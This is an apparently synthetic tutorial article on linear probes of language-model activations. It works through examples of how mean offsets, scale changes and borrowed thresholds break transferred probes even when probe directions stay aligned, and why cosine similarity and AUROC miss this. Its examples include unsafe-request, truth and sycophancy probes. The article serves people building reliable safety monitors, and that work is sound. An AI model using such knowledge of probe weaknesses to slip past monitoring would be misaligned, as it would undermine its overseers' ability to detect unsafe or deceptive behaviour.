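# How offset, scale and threshold shifts break linear probes whose directions still align

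## Linear probes, transfer and direction similarity

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text or an image from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The property might be whether a statement is true, a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained the probes separately from the network and compared them to thermometers, because a probe takes a measurement at one place in the network without changing what the network does. In ResNet-50, an image classification network, their probes' error rate fell from 0.94 near the input to 0.31 near the output, so a linear classifier could recover the image's class more easily from deeper layers.

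Probes have since become a tool of AI safety. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that fitting a probe takes a few hundred labelled examples and running it takes one matrix multiplication per input. An auditor with a working probe would like to reuse it on new data or on the model's next release, but reuse often fails. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, call the transfer of probes "notoriously brittle": a negation or a change of prompt format may be enough to break one. The probe's geometry, which can be worked through by hand, partly explains these failures.

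### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, the embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer computes something new for every position and adds it to the vector already there. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After layer L, the vector at a given position is

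x = e + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L,

where e is the embedding and f_k is what layer k added. This vector is the activation that a probe takes as its input. It has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models that Tsatsos studied.

The token position matters as much as the layer. Each layer's attention operation moves information between positions, so the vector at a sentence's full stop may carry information about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence of this in LLaMA-2-13B. They ran the model on a false statement about a city, replaced single activations with those from a matching true statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations at the statement's last word and closing punctuation were among those with a strong effect, and they trained their probes for this model on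 the layer 15 activations at the punctuation mark. Other researchers average over several positions, as Tsatsos does with the last eight tokens.

### The probe's score

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A linear probe computes the score w·x + b from an activation x and labels the input positive when the score exceeds zero. Machine-learning texts call the intercept b the "bias", a term unrelated to social bias. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no decision, so we can rescale both to give w length one. With this scaling, w is the probe direction, w·x is the activation's projection, and the probe labels the input positive when the projection exceeds the threshold τ = −b.

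A two-dimensional example shows how the weights w set the orientation of a probe's decision boundary and the intercept b sets its position. Let w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let b = −5. The activation (5, 5) has projection 3 + 4 = 7 and score 2, so the probe labels it positive. The activation (2, 2) has projection 2.8 and score −2.2, so the probe labels it negative. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is the straight line through (3, 4) and (7, 1), at right angles to w. Changing b to −7 while keeping w moves the boundary two units along w, parallel to its old position, and the point (4, 5), whose projection is 6.4, changes from positive to negative. If instead w becomes (0.8, 0.6) while b stays at −5, the boundary tilts but remains five units from the origin.

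Moving the activation from (3, 4) to (7, 1) left its projection at 5. In general, moving an activation any distance at right angles to w doesn't change its score. Two-dimensional space has only one independent direction at right angles to w, but a 4,096-dimensional activation space has 4,095.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of class means, μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive training examples and μ₋ is that of the negative examples. If the means are (3.6, 4.8) and (2.4, 3.2), their difference is (1.2, 1.6), which scaled to length one is the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the example above.

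Subtracting one class mean from the other gives a direction but no threshold, and researchers set the threshold in different ways. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) both put it at the midpoint between the projections of the two class means. In the example, the means project to 6 and 4, so the midpoint is 5 and b is −5. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps the direction fixed and fits only b. Marks and Tegmark use no intercept and instead subtract the data's mean from every activation, which is equivalent to putting the threshold at the midpoint when the two classes are the same size.

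Logistic regression fits w and b together. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. It chooses w and b to make the true training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because the fit uses every training example rather than only the two class means, it may separate the classes better than the line between those means, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

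The two recipes give different directions when activations vary more along some axes than others. Suppose the variance within each class in the example is four times as large along the first axis as along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated. A good classifier should then rely less on the noisier first axis. Dividing each entry of the mean difference by its relative variance gives (1.2/4, 1.6/1) = (0.3, 1.6), or (0.184, 0.983) when scaled to length one. In general, the direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives this direction when data is unlimited and the classes have the same covariance.

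They regard this tilt as a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the model represents truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, they added probe directions to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured the effect on the model's answers. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats false statements as it treats true ones. With directions derived from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

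### Transfer

Transferring a probe means training it in one setting, the source context, and applying it unchanged in another, the target context. Any preprocessing also stays unchanged. Tsatsos, for example, standardises activations before training and reuses the base model's means and standard deviations on the new model, along with w and b. A transferred probe is usually compared with a local probe, which is trained in the target context.

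Researchers can apply a trained probe to another layer of the same model, another dataset or another style of prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how strongly Gemma-3-27B prefers a given task, and applied each layer's probe to the activations of the other layers. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers and obtained over 95% accuracy on Spanish vocabulary in their two larger models. Gilg and colleagues also took a probe trained on the model's default assistant and used it while a prompt told the model to play an evil persona. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, even though those preferences correlate at −0.15 with the assistant's own.

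Finally, the model itself may change. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them to eight models made by further training those bases. The probes distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones about as well as before. But this does not hold for every kind of further training. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic persona, the original probe's predictions correlated at only −0.10 with the new model's preferences, while a local probe reached 0.71.

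### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the two directions in the example it is 0.6 × 0.184 + 0.8 × 0.983 ≈ 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 0.3 is far more than chance would produce.

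Researchers like the measure because it compares two probes directly, without running either on new data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common reading: a cosine near 1 means that two methods found the same direction up to scale, and a value well below 1 means that the directions really differ. There is also a formal reason to connect the cosine with transfer. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) considers a probe that learns to distinguish squares from circles on red objects and then meets blue ones. Let u_red and u_blue be the differences between the class means in each colour. Projecting the blue means onto the red probe's direction leaves a gap between them of

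cos(u_red, u_blue) × ‖u_blue‖.

At a cosine of 1, the probe keeps the whole gap between the classes; at 0 it keeps none, and below 0 it reverses the classes. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses cosines in a similar way to compare probes from 16 datasets. It finds high similarity within benchmarks and moderate similarity across them, and suggests that a shared direction partly explains why its probes transfer well.

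A cosine is only meaningful if both vectors use the same coordinates. Tsatsos found that cosines computed on unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across training splits of a single model family, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them. Similarity also depends on how the directions are estimated. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) converts logistic weights back to the original activation coordinates, omits the intercept, and compares directions learned from two halves of the same set of topics. For the last token of English text in one model, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for logistic weights. Some of the distance between two probes may therefore come from the fitting rather than the model. Ying and colleagues recommend Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights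 directions by how much the target data vary along them.

Gilg and colleagues measured cosine similarity and transfer separately and found that the two agreed. Probes from the later layers of Gemma-3-27B had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another and transferred well among those layers, whereas early and late probes were nearly orthogonal and transferred poorly. However, they measured transfer as the correlation between predictions and preferences. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying every prediction by a positive factor, leaves that correlation unchanged but can change yes-or-no decisions made at a fixed threshold.

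### Accuracy, AUROC and class separation

The table lists eight activations scored with the two-dimensional probe from above, whose threshold is 5.

| Example | True class | Projection w·x | Score w·x − 5 | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 7.4 | 2.4 | positive |
| B | positive | 6.2 | 1.2 | positive |
| C | positive | 5.8 | 0.8 | positive |
| D | negative | 5.4 | 0.4 | positive |
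| E | positive | 4.6 | −0.4 | negative |
| F | negative | 4.2 | −0.8 | negative |
| G | negative | 3.8 | −1.2 | negative |
| H | negative | 2.6 | −2.4 | negative |

Accuracy is the share of correct labels. The probe mislabels D and E, so its accuracy is 6/8, or 0.75. The true-positive rate is the share of positive examples that the probe labels positive, here 3/4, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that it labels positive, here 1/4. These two rates are the probe's operating point.

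AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Four positives and four negatives make 16 pairs, and the positive example scores higher in all of them except E against D, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 leaves only A above it, which lowers the true-positive rate to 1/4, the false-positive rate to 0 and accuracy to 5/8. The AUROC is still 15/16 because the order of the scores has not changed.

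Class separation, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two classes' mean projections divided by their common spread. The means in the table are 6 and 4 and each class has a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. If the projections of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, d′ determines the AUROC. In units of the common spread, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and the chance that this difference is above zero is

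AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For d′ = 2 the formula gives 0.92, close to the 0.94 from counting pairs. The intercept appears in neither quantity, whereas accuracy depends on it as well, through the threshold's distance from the midpoint.

A transferred probe's decisions can be barely better than chance even when its direction has a cosine close to 1 with a local probe's direction. A probe can also separate the two classes well when that cosine is close to 0.

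## Why aligned directions do not guarantee correct decisions

Projecting target activations onto a probe direction turns each input into one number. Suppose that positive and negative inputs are equally common and that the projections of each class follow a bell curve of the same width. Three quantities then describe the target data along that direction: the midpoint m between the two class means, the gap g between those means, and the spread σ, which is the standard deviation within each class. The class separation d′ is g/σ. The probe supplies the threshold τ, and its distance from the target midpoint, measured in spreads, is

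Δ = (τ − m)/σ.

A local probe with its threshold at the midpoint has Δ = 0. A transferred probe keeps the threshold τ from the source context, so Δ is nonzero if the target midpoint differs from τ, for example because all activations have shifted or grown.

### Accuracy depends on Δ and AUROC does not

In the AUROC formula, Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Φ(1) is 0.84, Φ(2) is 0.98, and Φ(−1) is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.

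The positive class has its mean d′/2 spreads above the midpoint, which is d′/2 − Δ spreads above the threshold. The probe therefore labels a share Φ(d′/2 − Δ) of the positives correctly. The negative class has its mean d′/2 + Δ spreads below the threshold, so the probe gets a share Φ(d′/2 + Δ) of the negatives right. With equally common classes, accuracy is the average of the two:

accuracy = ½[Φ(d′/2 − Δ) + Φ(d′/2 + Δ)].

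AUROC stays at Φ(d′/√2) whatever Δ is, because the intercept cancels from the difference between two scores: (w·x₊ + b) − (w·x₋ + b) = w·(x₊ − x₋). For a probe with d′ = 3, the formulas give:

| Δ | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.0002 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.07 | below 0.0001 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

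At Δ = 3 the probe misses 93% of the positives, even though a random positive still scores higher than a random negative 98% of the time. A threshold that is too low by the same amounts gives the same accuracies, but the errors are false alarms instead of misses. Threshold errors reduce accuracy less when the classes are further apart. At d′ = 6, accuracy is still 0.92 with a threshold that is off by two spreads.

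The bell-curve assumption is reasonable for language models. Ying and colleagues found that the projections within each class were largely normal in their data. Their proof of the AUROC formula also holds when the two classes have different spreads, provided that σ² is the average of the two variances. The accuracy formula needs equal spreads, and without them the midpoint is no longer the best threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that the equal-spread assumption failed for their probe of regulatory violations, so they chose AUROC as their main metric.

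### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is built on the same separation. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets set it out in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. In the theory, an observer has noisy evidence about whether something is present and answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity, measured by d′, is how far apart the evidence lies when the thing is present and when it is absent. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone who thinks they hear footsteps on a foggy night. If they are expecting a friend, they lower their criterion and conclude from weaker evidence that somebody is coming, but their hearing does not improve.

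Wixted (2026), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, shows how percent correct mixes sensitivity with response bias. Two people study a set of faces and then try to tell them from new ones. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for 74% correct overall. Both have a d′ of 2, even though the second person's lower score suggests a worse memory. The accuracy formula gives these scores for Δ = 0 and Δ = −1.

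Since the true-positive rate H equals Φ(d′/2 − Δ) and the false-positive rate F equals Φ(−d′/2 − Δ), anyone who knows both rates can solve for both unknowns. With z as the inverse of Φ,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and Δ = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses these estimators to study when language models choose to act. The estimators fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Landy describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each of the four counts of right and wrong answers.

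Experiments on language models' own answers support the separation between d′ and the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models' judgements of whether a text came from an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. In the 14 comparisons where answers were mixed enough to measure both quantities, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% reliably moved the criterion in every case, but d′ changed reliably in only 3 and by 0.10 on average.

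In such experiments, the observer moves the criterion while the evidence stays fixed. The same formula applies when the data move relative to a transferred probe's fixed threshold, because it depends only on the difference τ − m.

A nonzero Δ may also be deliberate. Landy derives the best criterion for an observer who knows how common the signal is and how bad each kind of error is. If both kinds are equally bad, the best Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of negatives to positives, divided by d′. For a probe with d′ = 3 that looks for one unsafe request among 99 safe ones, this is ln(99)/3, or about 1.5 spreads above the midpoint. A user who considers missed cases worse than false alarms would set the threshold lower. Transfer is a problem when it moves Δ away from the value the user chose.

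### What cosine similarity leaves out

Cosine similarity is computed from the two weight vectors, each divided by its length, so it doesn't depend on their scale or on the intercept b. Multiplying w by a positive number a while keeping b fixed leaves the cosine unchanged but moves the threshold along the probe direction from −b to −b/a. With b = −5, the weights (0.6, 0.8) put the threshold at 5 and the weights (1.2, 1.6) put it at 2.5, though their cosine is 1. Changing b from −5 to −50 would make the probe from the earlier example label all eight of its inputs negative, and the cosine between the old and new probes would still be 1.

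The position of the data drops out as well. A local probe built from class means takes its direction from their difference, μ₊ − μ₋, whereas the midpoint depends on their sum:

m = w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2.

Adding the same vector to both class means changes their sum but not their difference. In the earlier example, the means were (3.6, 4.8) and (2.4, 3.2), and the threshold was 5. Adding (1.2, 1.6) to each gives target means of (4.8, 6.4) and (3.6, 4.8). Their difference is still (1.2, 1.6), so the local direction matches the transferred one. But the means now project to 8 and 6, both above the threshold, and the point that was the average positive is now the average negative. With a spread of 1, Δ is −2 and accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.58. Logistic regression behaves the same way if its penalty does not apply to the intercept, because refitting on the shifted data changes b but not w.

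Mahalanobis cosine similarity has the same limitation, because the covariance it uses doesn't depend on the mean of the data. Ying and colleagues show that it predicts AUROC, which doesn't depend on Δ either.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found that decisions can change even when the probe does not. They trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in two models that take images and text, then froze each probe and replaced the user's request with a neutral placeholder or someone else's request. On public benchmarks, the scores moved by 0.26 to 1.86 standard deviations and 6.3% to 32.2% of predictions flipped. The request was hardly needed to rank these inputs, since a new probe trained without it had an AUROC at least as high in 15 of 16 configurations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that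 the flips came from shifts in the activations. Because a flip can correct an error as well as cause one, the flip rate measures how unstable the decisions are, not how much accuracy is lost.

### When alignment does determine the error

According to Proposition 1 of *How are linear representations learned?*, a transferred probe makes fewer errors as the cosine between the two contexts' directions rises, which seems to contradict the argument above. The proof uses the earlier example of a shape probe trained on red objects and applied to blue ones. The probe's direction is the red mean difference u_red, scaled to length one.

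The proof begins by subtracting the midpoint of the two blue class means from every blue activation. This puts the mean of the blue squares at u_blue/2 and the mean of the blue circles at −u_blue/2. Projected onto the red direction, the means lie at α‖u_blue‖/2 and −α‖u_blue‖/2, where α is the cosine between u_red and u_blue. The projections of each class follow a bell curve around its mean with standard deviation σ_blue, and the probe answers "square" when the projection exceeds zero. A square falls below zero with probability

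error = Φ(−α‖u_blue‖/(2σ_blue)),

and a circle lands above zero equally often. If ‖u_blue‖ and σ_blue stay fixed, a higher α always means a lower error. In a simulated network, the formula closely matched the measured error as α changed during training.

This is the accuracy formula with Δ = 0 and d′ = α‖u_blue‖/σ_blue. Alignment affects the error through d′, and centring has removed the threshold's contribution. Tsatsos derives the same relation for d′ alone, showing that if a model update only rotates the direction by an angle θ and leaves the spread unchanged, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation.

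A misplaced threshold can increase a probe's error much more than a moderate rotation does. Suppose ‖u_blue‖/σ_blue is 3. A centred probe then has an error of 0.07 at a cosine of 1, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.23 at 0.5. A perfectly aligned probe whose threshold is two spreads off has an error of 0.35. Rotation alone would produce the same error only if the cosine fell to 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees.

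The proposition is correct under its assumptions, the most important of which is the centring. Centring the blue data on the midpoint of its class means requires labelled blue examples, or at least a sample in which both classes are equally common, so that the overall mean is the midpoint. A probe transferred unchanged gets no such correction. A mean offset moves the midpoint away from the old threshold. A change of scale also moves it, because multiplying every activation by the same factor multiplies the midpoint too, even though it leaves ‖u_blue‖/σ_blue unchanged. Reusing a threshold on a new dataset or an updated model relies on the midpoint not having moved.

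The proof also treats σ_blue as fixed while α varies. But σ_blue is the spread along the probe's direction, so turning the probe generally changes it, unless activations vary equally in all directions. Turning the probe towards a direction with little variation may shrink the gap and the spread by the same proportion, which leaves d′ unchanged, so two probes with a low cosine can both separate the classes.

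Finally, α compares differences of class means. The cosine between the weight vectors of probes trained by logistic regression is a different quantity, and the proposition does not cover it.

### What each metric can detect

Suppose a probe with d′ = 3 and Δ = 0 performs poorly after transfer. Its threshold may be two spreads too high, or the classes may overlap so much along its direction that d′ is only 0.79. Accuracy is 0.65 in both cases, but other metrics distinguish them.

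| Metric | Before transfer | Threshold too high (d′ = 3, Δ = 2) | Classes overlap (d′ = 0.79, Δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the transferred threshold | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy at the best target threshold | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| True-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| True- and false-positive rates at the transferred threshold | 0.93 and 0.07 | 0.31 and 0.0002 | 0.65 and 0.35 |

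AUROC measures how well a probe ranks positives above negatives, but not whether its threshold is in the right place. The AUROC of Zhang and colleagues' probes fell to between 0.48 and 0.67 on benchmarks other than the one they were trained on, and no new threshold can fix a ranking that poor. But a model with a high AUROC can still make very bad decisions. Sadhu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a language model fine-tuned to flag unsafe text, on regulatory violations. Its AUROC was 0.908. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives that the model flags, was 0.158 at the original threshold and 0.804 after recalibration with ten labelled pairs. Qwen3Guard isn't a linear probe, but any classifier that applies a cut-off to a score can have the same problem.

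Some studies report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Like AUROC, this metric does not depend on the transferred threshold, because it is one point on the ROC curve, but it falls more than AUROC when the classes are less separated. When d′ falls from 3 to 2, AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92, while the true-positive rate at 10% false positives falls from 0.96 to 0.76. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in probes transferred between models. On the safety dataset BeaverTails, probes trained on the model being tested caught 82.0% of positives at that false-positive rate and transferred probes caught 55.4%, a larger gap than in AUROC.

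Accuracy at the transferred threshold falls in both kinds of failure, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. If one class is rare, the failure may not show up in accuracy at all. When only a tenth of the inputs are positive, the probe with Δ = 2 has an accuracy of 0.93, the same as the working probe, although it misses 69% of the positives. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of building damage assessment, points out that when positives are common, a model can raise its accuracy, recall and F1 by flagging more cases, without getting any better at distinguishing positives from negatives.

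A probe's measured accuracy on new datasets also depends on how the threshold is chosen. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets with Llama-2-13b-chat, and the best one recovered 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained on the target datasets. For most datasets, however, the study only checked whether correct answers scored higher than incorrect answers to the same question. For two datasets without such groups, it used the best threshold from the ROC curve. The 92.8% is therefore good evidence that the probe's direction transfers, but the study did not test whether a fixed threshold would transfer too.

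A rank correlation compares the order of the scores with the order of the labels, so it also stays the same when the scores are shifted or rescaled. For binary labels and a fixed class balance, it is AUROC on another scale. For graded labels, such as the strength of a preference, it can also reveal ordering errors within the positives or within the negatives, but it still cannot reveal a misplaced threshold.

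**Accuracy on matched pairs.** Here the probe receives a positive and a negative example and succeeds if the positive one scores higher. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice, and it involves no criterion. Landy proves that the success rate equals AUROC when the two examples are independent draws. Matched pairs are not independent: a true and a false statement about the same city share a topic and most of their words. Whatever the shared content adds to both scores cancels in the comparison. If the scores within a pair have correlation ρ, the success rate is

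Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))).

With d′ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the probe orders 99% of pairs correctly, but its AUROC is 0.76 and no single threshold gives an accuracy above 0.69. The midpoint between the two scores varies from pair to pair, so one threshold can't separate every pair.

Ranking within larger groups can give a lower figure than AUROC. Zhang and colleagues built groups of four from a safe scene and a hazardous one, each paired with a request to describe it and a request to act on it. Only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A probe that responds only to the scene gives both requests about the hazardous scene the same high score, so choosing the higher-scoring one is a coin flip that finds the unsafe request in half the groups. Its AUROC over all the examples can still reach 5/6 (0.83), because the unsafe case outscores two of the three safe ones and ties with the third.

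## Mean offsets between contexts

The simplest way to break a transferred probe is to move every activation by the same amount. Suppose that a persona, a language or a topic adds a constant vector t to each activation, whichever class the input belongs to:

x_target = x_source + t.

This vector is the mean offset. As in the earlier example of two shifted class means, the local direction stays the same, so its cosine with the transferred one is 1, but every projection changes by w·t. If the source threshold lay at the midpoint, its distance from the target midpoint is now

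Δ = −(w·t)/σ.

A positive w·t lifts both classes and causes false alarms, while a negative one causes misses.

### When the offset overlaps the probe direction

The shift w·t equals the length of t times the cosine between t and w, so a long offset can matter even when it is nearly orthogonal to w. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016, and at that cosine an offset of length 100 moves the projections by about 1.6. For a probe with a class gap of 4 and a d′ of 3, this shift is 1.2 spreads and lowers accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81.

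Offsets from real changes of context are not random, and training may not make a probe insensitive to them. Suppose that truth varies along (1, 0), that formality varies along (0.6, 0.8), and that the remaining noise is equal in all directions. If every training text is equally formal, formality adds the same vector to every activation, the intercept absorbs it, and the best probe direction is (1, 0). A more formal target context might add 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to every activation, which would raise every projection onto the probe direction by 3.

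If formality had varied widely in the training data, independently of truth, logistic regression would have tilted towards (0.8, −0.6). That direction is at right angles to formality, so the same offset would not move the projections, but the gap between the classes would shrink by a fifth. Marks and Tegmark describe this tilt for a feature that overlaps the truth direction and varies during training. Logistic regression does not tilt away from a feature that stays constant during training. Marks and Tegmark add that such overlap may be typical of deep networks if the superposition hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles.

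For a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements, negation is a feature that never varied. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied it with statements on six topics and their negations. They approximate the activation of a statement in dataset i as

x ≈ μ_i + y t_G + y p t_P,

where y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, whereas t_P reverses under negation. A probe trained on affirmative statements finds a mixture of t_G and t_P, so part of its failure on negated statements comes from its direction. Whatever moves true and false statements alike goes into the dataset mean μ_i, which affects only the threshold.

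In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on a set that mixed affirmative and negated statements, but Bürger and colleagues found that the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. The offset along t_G must be small compared with the gap between the true and false classes, because a large offset would have put many false statements of one kind above true statements of the other and lowered the AUROC. To handle the difference, they add a second direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements and fit a logistic regression to the two projections. In effect, the threshold along t_G then depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

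### Borrowed thresholds and a large shared mean

A threshold can also be wrong when the data stay where they are and only the direction changes. Let w′ be the direction of a local probe and μ the point halfway between its two class means, so that its threshold is w′·μ. Someone has another direction w, finds that its cosine with w′ is 0.99, treats the two as interchangeable and uses w with the local threshold. The midpoint along w is w·μ, so the borrowed threshold is wrong by

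(w − w′)·μ,

which can be as large as

‖w − w′‖ ‖μ‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(w, w′)) ‖μ‖.

At a cosine of 0.99 the square root is 0.141. If μ has length 100, the error can reach 14 units.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let w′ = (1, 0) and let the class means be (2, 100) and (−2, 100). The gap along w′ is 4 and the local threshold is 0. With w = (0.99, 0.141), whose cosine with w′ is 0.99, the class means project to about 16.1 and 12.1. The gap has hardly changed, but both classes are far above the threshold, so the probe labels almost everything positive. To guarantee a shift below 2, half the class gap, the cosine would have to be above 0.9998.

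The error reaches 14 only when μ lies along w − w′. If μ pointed in a random direction relative to that difference, the typical error in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.2, which is harmless. Either outcome is possible at a cosine of 0.99, and computing w·μ shows which one occurs. A transferred probe that keeps its own threshold avoids this mistake because its direction and threshold come from the same data. Its threshold is wrong only if the midpoint has moved along w.

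There is evidence that activations share a large mean. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-it descriptions of social situations under different persona prompts. Activations for the same situation under two personas had a cosine of about 0.99. They attribute this to the content of the situation, but the cosine was nearly the same for two different situations under one persona. A large vector common to all the activations would explain both figures. If each activation is the sum of that vector and an unrelated deviation, a cosine of 0.99 means the common vector is about ten times as long as the deviation.

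### A persona offset in sycophancy probes

Jain and colleagues also tested what happens to a probe when the persona prompt is removed. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when that makes it less accurate. They distinguish three modes: agreement out of warmth, flattery to win approval, and agreement to avoid conflict.

The source data came from 948 situations involving social pressure. The model received each one under four system prompts, which were a persona for each of the three modes and a neutral baseline. For the target data, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 new scenarios without personas, 20 for each mode and 20 for the baseline. In the mode scenarios, the situation itself was meant to bring out the mode, for example through a vulnerable person looking for reassurance or a hostile one threatening a confrontation. The baseline scenarios were neutral exchanges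 in which honesty carried no social penalty.

The probe's input was the last token's activation, which has 3,584 coordinates. The probe standardised each coordinate, reduced them to 50 principal components and applied multinomial logistic regression, which computes a linear score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Jain and colleagues trained the probe on the persona data and applied it to the persona-free scenarios, standardising the persona-free data either with the persona data's means and standard deviations or with their own. They also trained local probes on the persona-free scenarios and measured their accuracy by cross-validation.

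| Layer | Three modes, source statistics | Three modes, own statistics | Three modes, local probe | Four classes, source statistics | Four classes, own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.967 | 0.250 | 0.388 |
| 18 | 0.350 | 0.583 | 0.967 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.450 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 0.263 | 0.500 |
| 26 | 0.333 | 0.650 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 30 | 0.333 | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
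| 34 | 0.350 | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.263 | 0.350 |

Chance is 0.333 for three modes and 0.25 for four classes. Jain and colleagues describe transfer with source statistics as at chance in every layer. The one doubtful case is layer 22, where the probe classified 27 of 60 scenarios correctly. Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so one such result isn't surprising with six layers in the table. With the target's own statistics, the probe classified 49 of 60 correctly at the same layer.

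The gain is much weaker with four classes, and the accuracy of 0.300 at layer 26 can't be distinguished from guessing. One possible reason is that the baseline differs between the two sets. In the source data it is a neutral prompt in a situation full of social pressure, but in the target data there is no pressure.

The derivation in the paper explains why source statistics leave the offset in place. Let μ_j^P and σ_j^P be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j in the persona data, and μ_j^F and σ_j^F the same quantities in the persona-free data. The offset is δ = μ^P − μ^F. With source statistics, a persona-free activation becomes

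z_j = (x_j − μ_j^P)/σ_j^P,

and the average of z_j over the persona-free set is −δ_j/σ_j^P. The probe placed its boundaries around the origin, where the persona data were centred, but the persona-free data lie somewhere else. With their own statistics,

z_j = (x_j − μ_j^F)/σ_j^F,

the average is zero and the offset is gone. This recentring suits the experiment because the classes are equally common in both sets.

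The offset adds a fixed amount to each class's score. If one class gains much more than the others, the probe predicts it for nearly every input, so accuracy is about one third when three classes are equally common. The accuracies of 0.333 and 0.350 fit this explanation, although random predictions would give similar values.

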